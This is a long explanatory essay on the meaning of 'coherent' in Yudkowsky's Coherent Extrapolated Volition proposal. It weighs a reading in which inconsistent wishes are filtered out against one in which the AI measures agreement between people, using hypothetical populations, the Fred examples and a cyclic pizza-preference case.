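# What "Coherent" Means in Coherent Extrapolated Volition: Removing Inconsistent Wishes or Measuring Agreement

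## What coherent extrapolated volition proposes

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a very powerful artificial intelligence should do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed it in 2004. Roughly, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and had grown up further together, and it would act on those wishes where they cohere. People who work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what humans intend) still use the name, often loosely, but disagree about what "coherent" means.

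In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided building what he called a Friendly AI into three problems: keeping the system's goal fixed while the system rewrites its own code, choosing something good for it to do, and finding a framework for the goal that does not wipe out the human species by default. He thought the third was the hard part. CEV concerns only the second, which he compared to explaining why you want to fly to London rather than how a Boeing 747 works.

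### Fred and the two boxes

To explain why an AI shouldn't simply do what people ask, Yudkowsky starts with a man named Fred, who is choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A machine that did exactly what he asked would give him an empty box, which would hardly help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even though he asks for box A, and distinguishes it from Fred's decision to ask for box A.

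Yudkowsky describes the problem with giving Fred box A in four ways. Fred will be disappointed with A and would have been happier with B. He will predictably regret choosing A. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and A was only his guess. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B. All four descriptions favour box B here, but they can conflict in other cases. For example, a drug might leave Fred perfectly happy with an empty box that he would never have picked if he had known the facts. CEV relies mostly on the last description, what Fred would choose if he knew better, and gives some weight to predictable regret.

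A helper who knows Fred's volition must still decide how to act on it. The helper could open both boxes and let him look, quietly move the diamond into A, advise him to ask for B, or let him make the mistake and learn to be careful with boxes.

Yudkowsky then gives a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and is asked what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer, and chance events during those years would produce different Freds who would probably write different AIs. Yet Fred already has wishes that bear on the question. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covers the solar system with them.

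An AI that serves volitions needs a procedure for turning what it knows about Fred's mind and the world into an account of what Fred wants. Yudkowsky calls this procedure a "dynamic". He points out that a procedure with this name need not get Fred's wishes right, since it could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant and read the waving of the leaves.

### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky defines the CEV of humankind in one sentence, which he describes as poetic. In order, its clauses come to this:

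- "Knew more": correct people's factual mistakes, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
- "Thought faster": give people more time and ability to reason, so that someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks finds the simple way, with three ropes and a teddy bear.
- "Were more the people we wished we were": take account of how people would change their own characters if they could.
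- "Had grown up farther together": picture people developing in each other's company, not each alone in a padded cell.
- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": where humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made, keep the options open.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": act where wishes add up instead of working against one another, which Yudkowsky says is not a simple majority vote.
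- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": use only those desires that people would want the procedure to use.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted": allow the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

The clause about the people we wish we were does more than correct facts, and Yudkowsky gives it the longest example. Fred decides to kill a man named Steve, and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. If we could look inside Fred's mind, we would find that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. We would also find that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to become a being who hates nobody. If we extrapolate his growth in that direction, his hatred fades and he is horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. This reasoning holds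 even if Fred was right about Steve, because it sets aside one of Fred's desires in favour of another, based on what Fred himself hopes to become.

Yudkowsky included growing up "together" for two reasons. People shape one another, so a forecast that ignores this would be poor, and he also hoped to capture the social forces that make people nicer. He conceded that probably nobody can predict social interaction in the real world, and added that individual volition is no easier to predict.

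Yudkowsky later restated the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. There he imagines people who know everything the AI knows, can think as fast as the AI and weigh all the arguments, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. He illustrates self-knowledge with a man who campaigns against green shoes, believing he does so out of goodness, until a printout of his emotions shows a good deal of bitterness towards the people who wear them. None of the three idealisations corresponds to growing up together. Someone specifying CEV from the later page alone would therefore model people separately at a point where the 2004 essay has them influence one another.

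### Spread, muddle and distance

Some extrapolations deserve more trust than others. Yudkowsky introduced three quantities to track this. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. Your volition about a banana tomorrow has spread if, for example, there is a 30% chance that you will want one, because the outcome depends on quantum randomness, unknown facts or a calculation too large to carry out. It has no spread if you will predictably want one or predictably not want one.

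Muddle is self-contradiction. Suppose you would not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly if you didn't get one. Neither outcome would satisfy you. An observer could still predict your reaction to each, so there may be no spread. Fred's volition about the boxes would also be muddled if he refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refused to discuss what should happen if he was wrong, and was still outraged to find box A empty.

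Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self, and how firm the steps were that led to it. At a short distance, you would readily agree with the wish if it were explained to you. The plan with three ropes and a teddy bear is presumably an example. At a medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the wish looked obvious in hindsight. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart about Steve at this range. At a long distance, your present self would find the wish incomprehensible, rather than outrageous or annoying.

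Idealising a person can increase or decrease these quantities. Someone might be unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but if they would predictably move to Australia as a nicer person, the spread shrinks. If someone is undecided about what kind of person to become, that uncertainty affects hundreds or millions of other choices, and the spread grows. Extrapolating a wish to be better may also add a lot of distance.

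Yudkowsky argued that a friend should not extrapolate someone's wishes beyond the point where that person would readily agree, because people are bad at such guesses and too fond of meddling in other people's lives for their own good. If the person has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should not override them. Yudkowsky thought a machine called for different precautions, including rules tying the AI's influence to the degree of agreement. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI must not guess. It must leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

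### A first procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", meaning the first procedure the AI runs to find out what humanity wants, and did not intend it as a permanent government. The AI would also use it to work out which procedure humanity would want in its place. The narrow form of this question is how people would like their volitions extrapolated, and the broadest is what code they would want anyone to run. The answer could be a better way of extrapolating volitions, a constitution, a legislative procedure, or something other than a Friendly AI. The first version can therefore contain some mistakes, but it must be well defined as engineering, and good enough to answer extremely complex questions, before it can improve on itself.

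The proposal is indirect because Yudkowsky distrusts the programmers, including himself. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that good builders do not fill an AI with things they happen to approve of, like libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. In the 2004 essay, he argues the point through a thought experiment in which members of al-Qaeda are programming a superintelligence and are careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They would ignore advice to adopt your values, but they might accept advice to distrust their present selves, to ask what they would want if they knew more and thought longer, and to include everyone else in the question. Yudkowsky then takes the same advice himself. This is a good argument against writing in one's own principles, but it does much less to show that different people's extrapolations will be similar, and he did not claim to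 know that they would.

Coherent extrapolated volition pools people's wishes instead of having the AI serve each person's volition separately. Yudkowsky argued that separate volitions have no way to redesign the rules under which they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. A collective procedure can decide to hand power over to individuals, but there is no way to move from separate volitions back to a collective procedure. The meaning of "coherent" therefore matters a great deal, because a population that must give a single answer about its own successor procedure needs some way to get from many volitions to one output.

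### Aims without an algorithm

Yudkowsky describes an ideal that an AI would try to approximate: take a detailed model of each mind, insert new knowledge, have the person sit and think for a year, and see what they believe after fifty years of growing up. He also describes the sort of result he had in mind, such as 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of the population would agree to some proposition. He doesn't explain how to compute either, and warns near the end of the essay, "This says what I currently want. It doesn't say how to do it." He also allows that the right output might be that humanity does not want anything in this sense.

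Yudkowsky declared the essay obsolete in a note he added to it two days after writing the first version. He had decided that he was confusing the first procedure with a "Nice Place to Live", a future under CEV in which people might want to spend their lives. He now thought his rules about coherence and influence belonged mainly with the Nice Place to Live, because a first procedure that demanded too much agreement would be nearly impossible to replace with a better one. He kept the passage to show that he was still working the problem out, and said he might drop CEV entirely in 2005.

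He was not disavowing the whole idea, though readers have sometimes thought he was. Still, demoting these rules makes a specification awkward to write, because they are the ones that connect agreement to action.

In later writing on Arbital, Yudkowsky presents CEV as an ideal target for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI, but a bad choice for the first advanced AI anyone builds. CEV would have the AI pursue an open-ended goal autonomously, the goal refers to itself, and even a phrase like "know more" depends so heavily on values that the AI might first have to learn what people mean by their instructions. He would start instead with a "Task AGI", a general AI that carries out a limited job, and leave CEV for the second system. In a 2023 note he went further and doubted that unenhanced humans should try to implement CEV even with a long time to deliberate.

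Yudkowsky still has not given up on CEV. *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes CEV as his and Soares's attempt to answer the question in its title. It also calls the topic mostly a distraction at present, because nobody can yet aim a superintelligence at any chosen goal.

The term has drifted, and LessWrong's wiki page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* notes that people often use CEV for what an idealised version of one person would want. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, uses it this way to argue that even a dictator's extrapolated wishes would probably lead to a tolerable future. When CEV covers only one person, there is nobody else to agree with, so "coherent" can only describe how well that person's wishes fit together. When it covers all of humanity, "coherent" could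 be a test that each wish must pass, which removes irrational, contradictory or ill-informed wishes (the filtering reading), or a measure of how far people's extrapolated volitions agree (the agreement reading).

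## What "coherent" refers to in the texts

Some readers of the proposal have found the word "coherent" alarming. One took it to mean that the AI would ignore humanity's incoherent wishes. If humanity wished that nobody would build an all-powerful AI, the AI could ignore that wish as incoherent, and it could also ignore most people's lack of interest in conquering death. On this reading, people who reason badly would lose their say to people who reason well. The reader admitted that this was a caricature, asked for a better account, and would have preferred the word "collective".

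Another reader replied that "coherent" measures how far humanity agrees. If people did not care about death, their indifference would be coherent and the AI would respect it. But this reader also expected extrapolation to change people's minds. With more knowledge and some training in reasoning, they would want to conquer death, and the AI would act on that wish. The first reader found that just as frightening. The two now attributed the correction of people's wishes to "extrapolated" rather than "coherent", but still disagreed about whether an AI should correct them at all.

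Yudkowsky earlier called the proposal "collective volition", and in the 2004 essay an imagined objector still asks why anyone should "extrapolate a collective volition" when the AI could give each person their own wish. The older name indicates that the AI pools many people's wishes, but not what it should do when those wishes conflict.

### Four readings and 100 people

The filtering reading and the agreement reading each come in two versions, and all four can lead an AI to act differently. To see how, imagine a population of 100 people. The AI has already extrapolated each person's volition and must now decide whether to end ageing for everyone. It finds that:

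- 45 people want this, strongly and clearly.
- 15 want it mildly, but their wish is muddled, because they would also resent getting it.
- 10 could come to want it or to reject it, depending on chance, so their volition has spread.
- 20 do not mind either way.
- 10 oppose it, strongly and clearly.

On the first reading, "coherent" means that the AI should discard wishes that somebody judges irrational, so the result depends on the judge. A judge who thinks no sane person could want to grow old will drop the ten opponents, and ageing ends, while one who thinks life needs an end to have any shape will drop the 45 supporters.

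A milder filter has the AI act only on the consistent parts of each extrapolated person. The AI then has no usable wish from the 15 people whose wish is muddled, and the question stays open for the ten who could go either way. The other 55 people are each consistent, but 45 are in favour and ten are against, and the filter can't resolve a conflict between people.

The simplest way to measure agreement is to count the people on each side. If 60 people want to end ageing and 10 do not, ageing ends, even if 15 of the 60 would resent the result and the 10 care about it a great deal.

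The AI could also weigh the agreement, giving more weight to wishes that are clear, predictable and strongly held, and setting the opposition against the support. Most of the weight in favour would come from the 45 clear supporters. The 15 muddled ones would add little, and the ten opponents would have more influence than their share of the group. Whether ageing ends would depend on the exact weights.

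Some readers interpret coherence more strictly, and expect the AI to do nothing wherever people's values still conflict after extrapolation. On this reading, if even one person in 100 still firmly opposed stopping ageing, the AI would not stop it for anyone.

### The definition in the 2004 essay

Yudkowsky did define coherence, in a short passage that comes after his poetic sentence and his notes on each clause. He calls it "strong agreement between many extrapolated individual volitions". The volitions must be unmuddled and unspread on the matter they agree about, and there must be no strong disagreement to counter them. He then lists what raises and lowers it:

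- Coherence increases as more people actively agree.
- It decreases as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition takes less away.
- It increases as people support their wishes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy.

Yudkowsky adds that it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. Coherence determines what he calls influence, meaning everything the AI does to serve goals on which people's volitions cohere.

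This describes weighted agreement almost word for word. Among the 100 people, the 45 clear supporters meet all the conditions for agreement, and the ten opponents strongly disagree. The 20 who do not mind don't affect the total, because only active agreement and disagreement count. The 15 muddled supporters fail the condition that a volition be unmuddled, and the ten unpredictable people fail the condition that it be unspread. Yudkowsky gives no formula for deciding whether the 45 outweigh the ten. He expects that a small group with a strong, clear wish could sometimes block a larger, half-hearted one, which could not happen under a head count.

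The phrase "cohere rather than interfere" also points to agreement, since it comes from the physics of waves, where waves in step reinforce one another and waves out of step can cancel. Yudkowsky explains the comparison when asked how the AI would force people's volitions to cohere. He replies that it wouldn't. In Belfast, he writes, Catholics hate Protestants and Protestants hate Catholics, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so Gandhi's and King's wishes add up like the photons in a laser. Whether a wish coheres in this sense depends on what other people want. If two neighbours each want the other to leave the street, their wishes cancel even if both people are consistent and well informed.

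### Coherent wishes can be bad ones

Yudkowsky sometimes calls wishes coherent even when he disapproves of them, so the word presumably doesn't mean "rational" or "sensible". He says there are things he would refuse to help people get even if they wanted them "with coherent volitions", and he thinks a CEV should refuse too. Elsewhere he imagines that 80% of humanity turns out to be selfish after extrapolation and forms "one coherent unit", while the other 20% forms another. The larger unit might vote to take away the smaller one's say. Here "coherent" means only that the members of each group want the same thing.

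Yudkowsky puts the AI's sorting of people's wishes under a different clause, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Fred himself sets the standard for sorting his wishes, and the AI applies it before comparing him with other people. This may well make agreement more likely, for example if Fred and Steve both turn out not to want their hatred to count. But sorting wishes is not the same as finding agreement, since an AI that removed everyone's hatreds and mistakes could still find that the remaining wishes conflict.

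The essay also covers the alarmed reader's first example, the wish that nobody build such an AI. Yudkowsky writes that if people, once extrapolated, would not want their extrapolated volitions put into effect, the system replaces itself with something they would want, or shuts down in an orderly way. He expects the same if people would not want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them. So the AI would have to act on this wish if it survived extrapolation, but there is no guarantee that someone who opposes the project today would still oppose it after being extrapolated.

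Yudkowsky gives ageing as an example of a rule of nature that is the opposite of what he would choose, but he does not write an end to ageing into the first procedure. If the 100 people coherently wanted to go on ageing, nothing in his definition would let the AI set their wish aside as irrational. He also disliked giving wiser people's volitions more weight, because it came too close to taking away other people's votes.

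### Why it can look like a head count

Yudkowsky denies that coherence is a simple question of majority vote, but some of his wording suggests that it is. When a questioner, Christian Rovner, was uneasy that the procedure allowed a majority to overrule a minority, Yudkowsky replied that Rovner was uncomfortable because CEV was making something into "a majority vote rather than an Inalienable Right". In the same essay he asks whether the reader is sure they don't want "a tyranny of the 95% majority", and says that deciding how to judge wisdom would take a majority vote of extrapolated volitions. A reader who started with the questions and answers at the back could easily conclude that the AI just counts votes.

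These remarks seem to be about who decides, rather than how to add up the decisions. Rovner wanted some protection that no majority could remove, and Yudkowsky refused to let programmers write one in. "Majority vote" was shorthand for leaving the matter to the population. Yudkowsky is much less committed to voting when he describes what the AI would compute. He says that the AI is trying to extrapolate the volition of a population, which he calls a "statistical aggregate", and that something recognisable as individual volitions voting might or might not emerge from this. A head count seems hard to reconcile with that description, because it can't begin until there are separate volitions to count.

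The same passages show that lasting conflict does not always stop the AI. In Yudkowsky's examples, large majorities get their way over the objections of minorities, sometimes to his dismay. When he demoted his rules about coherence and influence, he worried that they might "require unrealistic unanimity", and he wanted a strong enough win to suffice for rewriting the first procedure.

One use of the word in the essay concerns a single person rather than relations between people. Yudkowsky says direct voting is a bad idea at present because people's decisions are "incoherent with their volitions", and he expects the AI to give way to direct votes as people become wiser. Fred's request for box A is incoherent with his volition in this sense. Yudkowsky is comparing what Fred asks for with what Fred wants, not sorting Fred's wants into coherent and incoherent ones.

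### The 2008 comment about "the coherent parts"

In August 2008, Yudkowsky explained the word in a way that sounds quite different. He objected to the claim that he expected the extrapolation of human morality to give a single outcome. He wrote that he had never said this, and that "coherent" did not imply that an extrapolated volition must be coherent. It meant that a Friendly AI run on an extrapolated human "should only act on the coherent parts". Where there are several attractors, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not try to choose between them.

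An attractor here is a set of views that a person could settle on. Suppose Ana would become either a nun or an atheist, depending on which arguments she heard first, but would want her children to be safe in both cases. The AI should then protect her children and not try to influence her future religion.

This comment is the best evidence for the reading that the AI acts only on each person's consistent wishes. It refers to "an extrapolated human", a single person, rather than to a group whose members could agree or disagree. The comment also carries some weight because Yudkowsky was explaining the word "coherent" itself, which he seldom did after 2004.

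Even so, the comment gives only limited support to filtering. Ana's problem is that she could turn out in more than one way, which the 2004 essay calls spread. She need not contradict herself at any point, and the AI does not choose between her possible faith and her possible atheism or treat either as a mistake to remove. The "coherent parts" of Ana are the wishes that all her possible later selves share, so coherence here is still a kind of agreement between versions of one person.

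In the poetic sentence of 2004, Yudkowsky used "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" for agreement among possible extrapolations, and "cohere rather than interfere" for the balance between people. By 2008 he was using "coherent" for both. He may have changed his mind about the word, but it seems more likely that he was writing quickly in the middle of an argument. The two ideas were always closely related. Near the end of the 2004 essay, he imagines that the AI will give emergency help only where "our superposed possible volitions are predictably mostly coherent", which covers both different people and different possible futures.

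LessWrong's wiki now quotes the comment near the top of its explanation of CEV, which makes it look more official than a reply in a discussion. The quotation was probably a late addition, since the edit history shows that an editor named Yoav Ravid added 411 characters on 13 December 2023, about the length of the quotation with its attribution. An older description just below it says the AI makes its prediction for "humanity as a whole" and determines which desires converge. A reader could therefore take either meaning of "coherent" from the page.

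### "Most existing humans" on Arbital

In Yudkowsky's later definition, on Arbital, the AI would do what people would want it to do if they were idealised, to whatever extent "most existing humans, thus extrapolated, would predictably want" the same things. He puts an asterisk after "want" to show that he means extrapolated wanting. He and others last edited the page in August 2023, so it is the most recent full statement of the target.

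The order of the steps is clearer here than in 2004. People are first "thus extrapolated", and then the AI looks for what they have in common. Agreement is also explicitly a matter of degree. The word "most" is new. In the essay, Yudkowsky asked for strong agreement between "many" volitions, which could be fewer than half. Of the 100 people, the 45 who clearly want to end ageing count as "many" but not as "most". If the AI also counts the 15 muddled supporters, the total is 60 and the condition holds. The later definition does not settle whether to count them, because "predictably" excludes spread but no word in the sentence excludes muddle.

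Further down the same page, however, Yudkowsky writes that a CEV is not necessarily a majority vote, and that a few people with a strong extrapolated preference might offset many with a weak one. Reading "most" as a head count would therefore be a mistake. "Most existing humans" is better taken as a summary for newcomers to the idea than as a change to the rule.

The page also covers cases in which people's volitions do not cohere. Nearly everybody might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then protect people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their pizza. Disagreement limits what the AI does to everyone, but the AI does not discard incoherent wishes or correct them as errors. If you want mushrooms and the rest of humanity does not, you can go on eating them.

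If the AI found no coherence anywhere, not even in a lot of people's wish to avoid being eaten by a paperclip machine, Yudkowsky would suspect that the programmers had picked a silly way to work out what somebody wants, and he would have them rethink it. He is equally unwilling to give up on a single person whose preferences are inconsistent. In his example of someone with circular preferences about pizza, he counts refusing to have anything to do with that person as an unhelpful response.

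### Can one person have a CEV?

The dispute resumed in 2026, after Habryka applied the term to one man in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. One reader objected that a single person has an extrapolated volition, and that "coherent" applies only when an AI combines the extrapolated volitions of many people. The reader argued that a person's contradictions disappear during extrapolation, because the AI can point them out to the idealised person and ask how to resolve them.

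The objector gave the example of someone who enjoys the feeling of heat in the mouth but has never distinguished hot food from spicy food. On learning the difference, the person might value high temperature, spiciness, both or neither, or might ask the AI to run several extrapolations and give each some weight. The objector argued that the person would be the one making this choice, so a separate "coherence" step would be unnecessary. Another reader replied by citing Yudkowsky's 2008 comment, and concluded that "coherent" refers mainly, but not only, to combining different people's volitions.

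The 2004 definition supports the answer. Yudkowsky asks for agreement between *extrapolated* volitions that are unmuddled and unspread, and he would have no reason to specify this if extrapolation always cleared up muddle and spread. Idealising someone can add to their spread, so some people may still be contradictory or unpredictable after the AI has idealised them as well as it can. The AI needs to detect this before it compares them with anyone else. The objector is right that the person should resolve what they can, and about the main use of "coherent".

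Other writers have tended to use "coherent" as the objector does. Armstrong (2014), in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, suggested that coherence and extrapolation might conflict. He observed that humans are close together compared with all possible minds, but much closer in everyday decisions than in large-scale ones. Whether someone is a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist or a libertarian, for example, is a weak guide to whether they are rude or polite. Armstrong evidently uses "coherence" to mean how close people are to one another. If the word meant the removal of each person's errors, it would be hard to see why extrapolation should threaten coherence.

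### How firmly the texts settle it

The 2004 essay supports reading "coherent" as weighted agreement about as firmly as an informal text can. Yudkowsky defines the word, says what raises and lowers coherence, and mostly uses the word that way. He demotes the rules, which weakens any claim that a faithful CEV must use them but does not change what he meant by "coherent".

What Yudkowsky has meant by "coherent" since the essay is less certain. His 2008 comment is good evidence that coherence can also apply within one person, though it is only a few sentences long and mostly about unpredictability. The Arbital page again describes coherence as agreement between people, but leaves out the essay's careful conditions. He never says that "coherent" gives the AI or its builders permission to throw out wishes they think irrational. The quality of a wish and the number of people who agree both matter,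 but readers who fear such permission consider only the first, and those who expect a head count consider only the second.

A specification that follows the 2004 definition has to deal with both unclear individual wishes and disagreement between people. After extrapolating each person, the AI must check whether their wish is still muddled or spread. It cannot exclude the people whose wishes are muddled or spread, because Yudkowsky gives muddled opposition less weight but still counts it. In the population of 100, the AI would have to decide how much weight to give the 25 people whose wishes are contradictory or unpredictable before it could compare the 45 clear supporters with the ten opponents.

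## Removing errors and contradictions from one person's wishes

### What can be wrong with a wish

Before an AI can compare people's extrapolated volitions, it has to deal with the problems in each person's wishes. There are several kinds of problem, and a correction that suits one can do damage when the AI applies it to another.

Some wishes depend on a false belief. Fred asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice when the refrigerator has only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because your friend would have asked for it if they had looked inside. In both cases, a single fact is enough to correct the request, and the person would accept that fact at once.

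Other wishes come from poor reasoning. Yudkowsky's example is someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family, but would give up that wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Correcting poor reasoning is less reliable than correcting a factual error, because the outcome may depend on which arguments the person hears and in what order.

A person may also disown a desire, as Fred disowns his hatred of Steve. In Yudkowsky's simpler version, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky does not think that killing Steve would help Fred. He suspects that if people routinely edited their own characters, we would treat Fred's regret after losing his hatred just like his regret after opening the wrong box.

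But a person can be wrong to disown a desire. Someone whose parents taught them that dancing is wicked might hope to lose the urge to dance, and an AI that acted on that hope would discard the urge. The AI should therefore correct beliefs before it asks which desires a person disowns, because someone who no longer thought dancing was wicked might no longer want to lose the urge. Even then, as Yudkowsky concedes on Arbital, giving people more self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others.

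Muddle is harder to correct, because the person may not have missed any fact or argument. The person with the muddled wish for a banana may know everything about bananas. In a preference cycle, a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each preference looks reasonable alone, and the contradiction appears only when all three are considered together.

Spread, such as Ana's uncertain religious future, is not a defect in this sense.

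### Deleting, repairing or leaving it to the person

An AI that finds a defect could delete the wish, repair it, or leave the matter to the person.

Deleting a wish is simple, but it throws away whatever was sound in it. If the AI deletes Fred's request for box A, Fred gets no box, although he still wants a diamond. The loss is worse in the story of Steve, where Fred hopes to become a "celestial being of pure energy" who won't hate anyone. No such beings exist, so an AI that deleted every wish involving a false belief would delete this hope, and with it the reason for setting aside Fred's decision to kill Steve. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI instead predicts that Fred's wish to stop hating will grow stronger over the years, even after he learns that the beings are a myth.

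A repair keeps the underlying wish and corrects what was wrong with it. In a discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article by Luke Muehlhauser and Williamson, one commenter explained how this might work. In the commenter's example, the AI builds an accurate model of how a person makes decisions, and the model predicts that the person will drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water. The AI then separates what the person ultimately values from what they believe, substitutes its own more accurate beliefs, and runs the model again. This time, the model predicts that the person would choose water.

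The commenter warned that human minds are too messy for this to be easy. The method has to separate values from beliefs, and some opinions are both. If someone thinks that life needs an end to have any shape, it isn't obvious whether the AI should check this against the facts or respect it as a value.

The AI could also leave the decision to the person, perhaps after giving them advice. The reader who found the word "coherent" alarming wanted this. The reader thought that if someone does not care about conquering death, the AI should say that it doesn't understand and ask why, rather than simply go ahead. A defender of the proposal replied that the AI could save a lot of time by simulating the whole conversation. If the simulated person wished that the AI had started preventing death right away, the AI could grant that wish too. But if the simulation is inaccurate, the real person never gets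 the chance to say so.

Leaving decisions to the person also has a limit. Yudkowsky imagines a genie that tries to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous. Fred indignantly tells it to stop answering back, and it grants the wish. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting it and murdering him with a gun.

### One hundred people before correction

The AI had already extrapolated the 100 people in the previous section. To see how correction changes a result, suppose we ask 100 other people, whom it has not yet corrected, whether to end ageing. Ten are for it, 60 are against it, and 30 are indifferent.

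Of the 60 opponents, 25 rely on a false belief, such as that people who stopped ageing would spend centuries frail and in bed, and would switch sides if they learned otherwise. Another 15 contradict themselves, because they would resent growing old and would also resent having the AI prevent it. The remaining 20 have their facts right, do not contradict themselves, and hold a settled conviction, such as that each generation should make way for the next. In this example, the AI has checked the ten supporters and the 30 indifferent people just as carefully and found nothing to correct.

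| What the AI does | For | Against | Wishes removed or set aside | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everyone as they are | 10 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Deletes defective wishes | 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Repairs the 25 and sets the muddled aside | 35 | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Calls all opposition irrational | 10 | 0 | 60 | 30 |

Deletion and repair start from the same diagnosis of these 25 people. If the AI deletes their wishes, opponents still outnumber supporters two to one, but if it repairs them, supporters lead. Deletion treats the 25 as though they had no view on ageing, when they have one they would hold firmly once they knew more. Repair is clearly closer to what Yudkowsky describes, since he gives Fred the box Fred would have chosen rather than nothing.

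Setting aside the 15 muddled people is a simplification, because the 2004 definition still counts muddled opposition at a reduced weight. If the AI gave each of them half a vote against ending ageing, the result would be 35 to 27.5. If they could all work out what they wanted, the result would be 50 to 20 if they all came to support ending ageing, 35 to 35 if they all came to oppose it, and somewhere in between if they split. These counts also ignore how strongly people feel, which matters once the AI compares one person with another.

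If an AI calls all opposition irrational, the vote is ten to none, which looks unanimous but represents only a tenth of the population. For the 25 people with a false belief, the AI can name the belief and predict what each person would say on learning the truth. For the 20 with a settled conviction, it can point only to the conviction itself, so it has no grounds for calling its disagreement with them a correction.

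### The pizza cycle

Arbital gives an example of a contradiction that nobody can remove just by pointing it out. Someone offered two slices of pizza will choose onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom, and mushroom over onion. Yudkowsky notes that experimenters in behavioural economics have produced such cycles by picking three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. This person might prefer onion to pineapple because onion is savoury, pineapple to mushroom because mushroom is slimy, and mushroom to onion because onion lingers on the breath.

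To get a ranking out of this, the AI has to give up at least one of the three preferences, and any of them will do:

- Without "onions over pineapple", the ranking is pineapple, mushrooms, onions.
- Without "pineapple over mushrooms", it is mushrooms, onions, pineapple.
- Without "mushrooms over onions", it is onions, pineapple, mushrooms.

All three rankings are consistent, and each keeps two of the person's three preferences. Every topping comes first in one ranking and last in another. So the AI can't choose a ranking by requiring consistency, or even by requiring the smallest possible change. It needs to know something else about the person, such as whether they care more about texture or about their breath.

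Yudkowsky suggests four ways to help. The AI could offer all three slices at once and see which one the person takes. It could work out which slice would make them happiest, based on their brain chemistry. It could let them choose their own toppings and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Or it could predict what they would ask for after learning about their own circular preferences. If the prediction varied wildly with the wording of the explanation, the AI should fall back on one of the other methods.

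These methods can give different answers. The person might take onions when they see all three slices, but enjoy pineapple most. Yudkowsky doesn't rank the methods, so a specification would have to rank them or let the person choose one.

He also gives examples of unhelpful responses. One is to give the person green peppers because the helper likes them, even though the person would rather have any of the other three. Another is to give them pepperoni because it would taste best to them, even though they are a vegetarian. There was nothing inconsistent about their vegetarianism, and an AI that repairs some of a person's preferences should not override others that need no repair.

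The usual reason for calling a cycle of preferences a defect is that it can cost people money. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. They would pay a little each time to swap an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple. This series of trades, which philosophers call a money pump, leaves them with the apple they started with and less money.

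That does not make every cycle worth repairing. AI Impacts lists several reasons why an agent might never get rid of one. It may not notice the cycle, the likely loss may be too small to matter, or it may be unable to change its preferences. It may even decide that losing the money was fine, because it was happy with every trade. The page is about AI systems, but all of this applies to someone ordering a pizza. An AI that is trying to help this person has no reason to run a money pump on them, so it can usually leave the cycle alone. It needs a repair only when it must pick one of the three outcomes on the person's behalf. (A vote can also produce a cycle when every voter is consistent, and correcting the voters does nothing to prevent that.)

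### Is it a mistake to have no preference?

Someone may also be unable to rank two options. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two piles of ten dollars would make you prefer that pile. If you still have no preference after the dollar is added, you have a "preferential gap", and your preferences are incomplete.

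Writers on AI have often treated incomplete preferences as a defect, citing what they call coherence theorems. AI Impacts gives the standard argument, which is that if your preferences do not fit expected utility maximisation, someone can get you to give up things you value for no gain. Maximising expected utility means always choosing the action with the best average outcome, after weighting each outcome by its probability.

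A later critic examined the theorems cited for this claim and argued that none proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the best known one, that an agent's preferences fit the expected utility pattern if and only if they meet four conditions. One is completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The theorem has nothing to do with losing money or being open to exploitation. Some of the other theorems are about beliefs rather than preferences, and another assumes completeness.

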